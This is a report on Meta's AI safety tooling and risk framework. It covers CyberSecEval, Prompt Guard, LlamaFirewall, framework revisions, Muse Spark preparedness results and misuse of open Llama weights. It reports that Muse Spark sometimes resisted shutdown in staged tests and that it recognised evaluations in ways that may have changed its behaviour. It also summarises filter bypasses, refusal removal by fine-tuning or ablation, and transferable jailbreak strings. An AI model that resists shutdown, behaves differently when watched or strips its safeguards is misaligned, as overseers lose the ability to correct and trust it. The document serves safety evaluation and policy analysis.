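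Meta's detection rules flagged insecure code in an average of 30% of tests across the seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models. Meta's researchers checked a sample of 50 outputs per language by hand and found that 96% of the flagged outputs were insecure, but that the rules caught only 79% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold for all the tests, the models wrote insecure code in about 36% of them (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79). This rate does not describe everyday programming, because every test starts from a place where a person had already made a mistake.

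Bhatt and colleagues also reported that models that were better at programming wrote more insecure code. Their method exaggerates this pattern because it measured code quality by similarity to the original code, which contained the security flaw. A model that copied the original faithfully would look both more skilled and less secure. The rate of insecure code had hardly changed by 2024, when Llama 3 405B failed 31% of the completion tests and GPT-4 Turbo failed 30%.

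To test whether models would help with cyberattacks, security specialists combined sentence fragments into requests and used a Llama model to make them more varied. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten attack stages or techniques. A program first identified refusals, then two language models classified the remaining answers by whether they would help an attacker. On average, the tested models complied with 53% of the requests. They complied more often when a request could have an innocent purpose, such as listing the machines on a network.

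The team checked the automatic judges by reading 465 answers itself. Of the answers the judges had flagged as helpful to an attacker, 94% were helpful, and the judges had flagged 84% of all the helpful answers. But whether an answer "helps" is partly a matter of opinion. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a 2026 review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of its kind but notes that Meta reported no statistic for how well human raters agreed with one another.

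A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the second version of the benchmark, therefore adds a false-refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound like hacking. The two rates should be read together. In one in-house test in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 helped attackers in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5. But Muse Spark 1.1 also refused 5.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5.

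The fourth version, from April 2025, shifts to defence by testing whether models can analyse attacks for a security team and repair vulnerable code, according to Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025).

### The hacking study with Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether a model's help makes any difference to an attacker, which refusal tests cannot show. The participants were 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the others had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a practice hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to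 gaining higher privileges.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved under 2 minutes on each. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Meta concluded that the model gave no meaningful "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it.

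The data for novices do not support so strong a conclusion. A non-significant result means only that chance could explain the difference. If the range of plausible effects is roughly symmetrical around 22% and includes zero, it also reaches 44% or more. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers' results varied so much that only large effects would have been detectable.

Everyone also used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Other factors would make it look less useful. Some volunteers were running late for meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the model.

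The paper's other attack tests were automated. The Llama 3 models tried 85 times to carry out a simulated ransomware attack without human help, and never broke into the target machine. These results apply to models from 2024, but Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 has dangerous hacking abilities without safeguards.

### Prompt injection

The 2023 launch barely addressed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison found only one mention of it in the launch documents, and that mention wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That is jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker rather than, as is usual in prompt injection, the victim. A content filter offers little protection against prompt injection, since an instruction to forward someone's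 email contains nothing violent or obscene. Willison thought prompt injection far more important than either of CyberSecEval's original tests and suspected that Meta said little about it because, like everyone else, it had no solution.

Meta soon added prompt injection to its tests. In *CyberSecEval 2*, between 26% and 41% of prompt injections succeeded, depending on the model. In July 2024, Meta released Prompt Guard, a small classifier for incoming text. Its documentation correctly distinguishes injections from jailbreaks. Within a week, the security company Robust Intelligence reported that a simple change to the text raised the share of attacks getting past Prompt Guard from under 3% to nearly 100%.

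The next attempt, LlamaFirewall (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025), combined several defences for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. An improved Prompt Guard screens incoming text. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to check the agent's reasoning and actions, and stops the agent if they drift from what the user asked for. CodeShield scans the code that the agent writes.

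Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Vaughan (2026), citing Meta's paper in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, reports that the share of successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%. Whether the added protection justifies the lost tasks depends on how common attacks are. If an agent does 10,000 tasks and encounters 10 attacks, LlamaFirewall would prevent between one and two successful attacks. The agent would also complete 500 fewer tasks, if the loss applies equally to tasks without an attack. That may be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account, but probably not for one that summarises news.

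*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the new Prompt Guard detected 97.5% of the attacks in a private Meta dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That is much better than Llama Guard's record, but if only 1 message in 1,000 were an attack, about nine in ten of its alarms would still be false.

CodeShield's reported precision (96%) and recall (79%) are identical to those of the rules used to score CyberSecEval's coding tests, and it covers about the same number of patterns and weaknesses. If it uses essentially the same rules, it will do well on CyberSecEval almost automatically, and the benchmark cannot detect the insecure code that CodeShield misses.

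Models have since become much better at resisting injections without a separate filter. In Meta's AgentDojo tests, which used no such filter, 11.9% of attacks succeeded against the first Muse Spark and 0.7% against Muse Spark 1.1. The LlamaFirewall test used a different setup, so its 1.75% is not directly comparable with the 0.7%.

### Whether Meta still maintains and uses the tools

Meta keeps the Purple Llama code available but seems to have done little new work on the protective tools since 2025. By June 2026 Meta had closed its public code for Llama 3 and Code Llama to further changes by archiving it, but it had not archived Purple Llama. The latest release of the LlamaFirewall package was on 29 May 2025, according to piwheels' *llamafirewall* page. A summary by Exceeds AI, a service that tracks programmers' work, describes the February 2026 changes to Purple Llama as cleanup and updates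 to outside software. Work on the benchmarks continued somewhat longer, with a paper on the tests for security teams in September 2025.

It is unclear whether Meta's Muse models use any of these tools. Chennabasappa and colleagues wrote in April 2025, a year before the first Muse model, that Meta was using LlamaFirewall in its products. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, summarises the safeguards as refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, but does not name the software behind them. In its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta withholds some details of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse to avoid weakening them. Meta also advises developers who use the model to add their own controls, such as a strict list of permitted tools and a workspace isolated from other systems.

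## Risk judgements before release and evidence from use afterwards

Filters such as Llama Guard deal with everyday misuse. For far larger harms, such as a biological attack, Meta has rules about whether it may release a model at all.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) works backwards from catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date security. It then describes a threat scenario that could lead to that outcome, in which an AI system enters the network, finds valuable data and steals it or holds it to ransom, very quickly or for much less than criminals charge. Finally, it names the abilities a model would need, such as solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional can. If a model has all these abilities, Meta investigates whether it could make the scenario possible.

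An outcome has to meet four conditions. There must be a plausible route to it that Meta can simulate, the harm must be catastrophic, and it must be either immediate or beyond remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it with existing tools. Only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons made the list. The framework then has three risk levels:

- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and no safeguard can remove that risk in the planned use. Meta stops development.
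- **High:** the model gives significant help towards a scenario but not enough to carry it out. Meta does not release it, and adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help. Meta may release it.

The word "uniquely" makes the critical level hard to reach. If a competitor's model offers the same help, Meta's model arguably doesn't uniquely enable anything, so the limit could shift whenever another company releases a model. When a model seems to reach the critical level, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it writes new scenarios and rates the model again. This is defensible because each scenario covers only part of what would lead to a catastrophe, but it lets Meta change the threshold after a model has reached it. The framework has no numerical measure of "significant"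 help and leaves that judgement to senior managers.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades AI companies' risk management, gave Meta 22% in July 2025. The highest score, Anthropic's, was only 35%. SaferAI was grading Meta under this first version of the rules.

### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of what now counts as dangerous, but a comparison with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows that the prescribed response to a dangerous model is less strict in some places.

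| | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level | Model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot fix this | The same, or further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario | Tighter |
| Response to critical | Stop development | Continue only if risks are "within acceptable levels" | Looser |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
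| High level | Significant help towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to one | Little change |
| Response to high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser in name |
| Baseline for "net new" harm | Existing tools | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Tighter |
| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | Adds loss of control | Tighter |

The change at the high level is smaller than the labels suggest. Version 1.1 already called for Meta to reduce a high risk to moderate, and Meta could release a moderate-risk model. Version 2 makes this explicit and requires Meta to validate the safeguards first. At the critical level, Meta dropped its plain commitment to stop work. But version 1.1 let work resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards, while version 2 requires Meta to have built and validated them.

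The new baseline matters more. If a public chatbot already lets amateurs carry out some kind of attack, that attack could fall outside version 1.1 of the framework because it was possible with existing tools. It still counts under version 2, which uses a world without general-purpose AI as the baseline. Meta also lowered the level of security it assumes a cyberattack victim has, from best practice to what is typical for that kind of company.

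Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta watches for the failure of two controls, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it in use, instead of listing the disasters that might follow. One of its scenarios is a model whose behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour afterwards.

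Under version 2 of the framework, a model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, is rated "moderate or lower" risk for the main hacking scenarios. A model that does better is provisionally rated "high" until Meta has tested it on realistic networks. For biological weapons, the framework's example of an acceptable safeguard is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when the person asking uses known tricks to get around refusals. Meta may set a higher standard for riskier releases.

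Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, and its director of alignment and risk assign the risk level and decide on deployment. Wang also leads the division that builds the models. The framework provides for internal review and oversight by Meta's board, but gives no outside body a veto. Meta also writes in the framework that it deploys LlamaFirewall, a Purple Llama tool, against prompt injection, but does not specify in which products.

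Meta released Muse Spark Open under the renamed Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the announcement, Meta wrote that the framework covers "the most severe risks" and that the model had met the framework's thresholds. The announcement doesn't give the thresholds or any differences from version 2, so the new name is not evidence that the rules are tighter or looser.

### Testing Llama 3 for help with weapons

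Meta ran its most direct test of weapons risk before it had a framework. In the test, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. One group used only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists then scored the plans for accuracy, detail and chance of success.

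The model brought no significant improvement, and Meta concluded that releasing it carried a low risk. The study was better designed than the hacking study because it had a separate control group. Meta wrote that it had checked that the sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams or the range of effects the data could rule out. The study also covered planning on paper and not laboratory work, where many real attempts would probably fail, and its result applies to the models of 2024.

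### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

By April 2026 Meta's answer was less reassuring. In its preparedness report on the first Muse Spark, Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help with a threat scenario. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Expert virologists averaged about 22% when the test's makers gave them the test in 2025.

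With safeguards in place, Meta lowered the model's risk rating to "moderate or lower" and released it in its own apps. The deployed system refused 98% of BioTIER's requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta's rate is far above the framework's example, but repeated attempts could still succeed. If each dangerous request had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, someone who sent 35 would have about an even chance of getting at least one. Real requests aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why Meta also looks for users who keep trying.

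In a broader test of Meta's content rules, an attacking language model that adapted its approach over several turns got Muse Spark to break the rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of those rules don't concern weapons, so the 44.6% figure is not an estimate of the biological risk.

Meta rated the other two risks "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of one set of hacking challenges on the first attempt but none of the longer, more realistic scenarios in another. The evidence on loss of control was more mixed. Meta judged that the model was too weak at long research projects to speed up AI development dangerously, and not good enough at pursuing a hidden goal to evade monitoring. But in staged situations it sometimes resisted being shut down, and it scored 47.7 on a test of such misbehaviour, while GPT-5.4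 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.

In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the same safeguards were adequate for a new version, again within Meta's own apps. With Muse Spark 1.1, Meta then opened the model to outside developers, whose software could connect it to tools.

### A model that recognises tests

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Muse Spark before release and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often detected that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do.

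In its follow-up, Meta found signs that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of these three evaluations measured dangerous abilities or affected the launch decision, and most used publicly available material that the model might have seen in training. On Meta's private tests of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested.

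This is useful evidence, but it depends on what the model writes down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could make a whole set of results look credible. This would affect the three ratings differently. Hidden ability could not have raised the chemical and biological rating from moderate to high, because Meta had already chosen high, but the model may refuse more reliably in tests than in use. The hacking score may be too low. The loss-of-control rating is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it relies partly on tests of the model's inclinations, and Muse Spark mentioned being tested in some of those.

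The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios in which a model under pressure can choose between safe and dangerous tools. Muse Spark was less inclined to take harmful actions than other leading models. This is encouraging, but even on an outside benchmark, a model could produce such a result by recognising the test.

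### Muse Spark Open and retraining

Meta's monitoring does not cover downloaded models, and it can be cheap to retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish retrained the 70B Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics chip for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

In version 2 of the framework, Meta promises that before releasing weights it will consider attackers who can retrain the model, and will itself train the model on dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. It also promises to update a preparedness report when a closed model becomes open.

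For Muse Spark Open, Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement does not mention tests on retrained copies and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. It is unclear whether Meta had published the promised full report by early December.

The omission matters because Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a successor to the model that Meta had rated "high" before safeguards. If the newer model is at least as capable in biology, Meta needs evidence that its safeguards survive retraining. Filtering the training data might be one safeguard that does. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models, which then resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of such material. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to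 them, and the result may not hold for a model more than a hundred times larger.

Retraining Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters, takes far more hardware than retraining Llama 2, but the software is free. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model. Kitson reported that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

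### How widely developers use Meta's open models

Meta reported nearly 350 million Llama downloads in August 2024, more than 650 million that December and one billion in March 2025. The August figure covered downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while the December figure included downloads of models that others had derived from Llama. Meta counted more than 85,000 of those derivatives on Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

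Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. The count can also be too low, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers. The number of derivatives includes abandoned experiments but omits those that companies keep private. The figures show that Llama was very popular, and Fortune (2026) credits it with giving Meta influence over other developers while its competitors earned more from their closed models.

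That influence has since shrunk. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in their share of recent downloads, by about 17% to 16%. By November 2026, American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open models, according to a congressional report covered by The Record. The models are good, cheap and easy to adapt. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers said that China's adoption of open weights was narrowing its gap with the United States.

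Meta introduced Muse Spark Open in October as the most capable American open-weight model. By 3 December, Amazon's Ergo held that position, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models and that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

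### What people have done with the weights

Some important safety research required access to model weights. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the internals of Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had built from the first LLaMA, to search for strings of text that override refusals. Many of the strings also worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights the researchers had never seen, which exposed a weakness in products that millions of people were using. Few of the strings worked on Claude 2.

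A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, including Llama models. They found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity, a pattern they could measure and change. Blocking it made the model stop refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The finding helps explain why refusal training is so fragile, but it also gave everyone a way to remove refusals without retraining.

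The best-known case of unwanted use is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers in China, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it using a 13B Llama model. Meta replied that this broke its acceptable use policy and that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The researchers had trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, and their paper does not show that any unit used it. The case is strong evidence that the licence did not restrain a foreign army's researchers, but it does little to show that Llama made that army more capable.

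Days later, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, making an exception to its ban on military use.

In another case, from February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests on Western social media and reporting them to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run at least partly on a Llama model. OpenAI noticed because the developers had asked ChatGPT for help with the code. If they had used Llama for that too, neither company would have had any record of it.

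### The arguments tested against the record

The record supports Meta's claim that open weights help people study and adapt AI. Zou's and Arditi's experiments needed access that closed services don't give, and thousands of developers built on Llama. The record equally supports the critics' claim about control, because people cheaply removed the models' refusals and the licence did not stop users Meta had tried to exclude.

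It is harder to tell how much harm or benefit would have happened anyway, because neither download counts nor known incidents show this. A billion downloads might reflect great benefits or mostly automated traffic, and many of the users could have chosen another model. Incidents are easier to discover on a company's own servers than on private machines, so a closed model may appear to have a worse record simply because its owner can see what people do with it.

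The absence of a known catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If each of 20 releases had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, there would still be a 98% chance of seeing none. The older Llama models were also much less capable than Muse Spark Open, so their record is little help in predicting what a determined group could do with the new one.

Strong Chinese models weaken the arguments both for and against any single release. If an attacker can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker American model may add little danger, but also little benefit for a university or a small company. An uplift study could measure the difference by giving one group Muse Spark Open and another the best alternative available for download. Under version 2 of Meta's framework, though, a small difference would not excuse a release, because the framework's baseline is a world without general-purpose AI.
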